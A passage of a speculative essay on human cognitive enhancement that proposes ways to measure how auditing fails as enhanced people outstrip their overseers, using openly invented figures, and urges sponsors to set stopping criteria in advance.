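Before anyone is enhanced, researchers could measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They could pay people of different abilities to hide false entries in a company's accounts and record how often ordinary auditors found them. Suppose, with invented figures, that auditors catch 60% of the entries hidden by people of their own ability, and that each 15-point advantage cuts the rate by a quarter. Auditors would then catch 34% at a gap of 30 points and 8% at a gap of 105. If the rate hardly fell, because false entries leave traces however clever the person hiding them is, the case for relying on checks would be much stronger.

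Other signs would appear once there were modestly enhanced adults. Observers could check whether enhanced people report one another's misconduct as often as their unenhanced colleagues do, whether they spread across many professions or gather in one company, and whether those with authority keep friends who contradict them. The most telling cases would be those in which an enhanced person lost a dispute and obeyed a decision they thought foolish and could have got round. Overseers should also watch their own behaviour, for example by counting how many reviews they waive each year.

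Bad results from adding 30 IQ points would be strong evidence against going further, because that should be the easiest case for existing institutions to handle. Sponsors should write down in advance which results would make them stop, because after twenty years of good results, enhanced people would be very good at arguing that the next step was safe.
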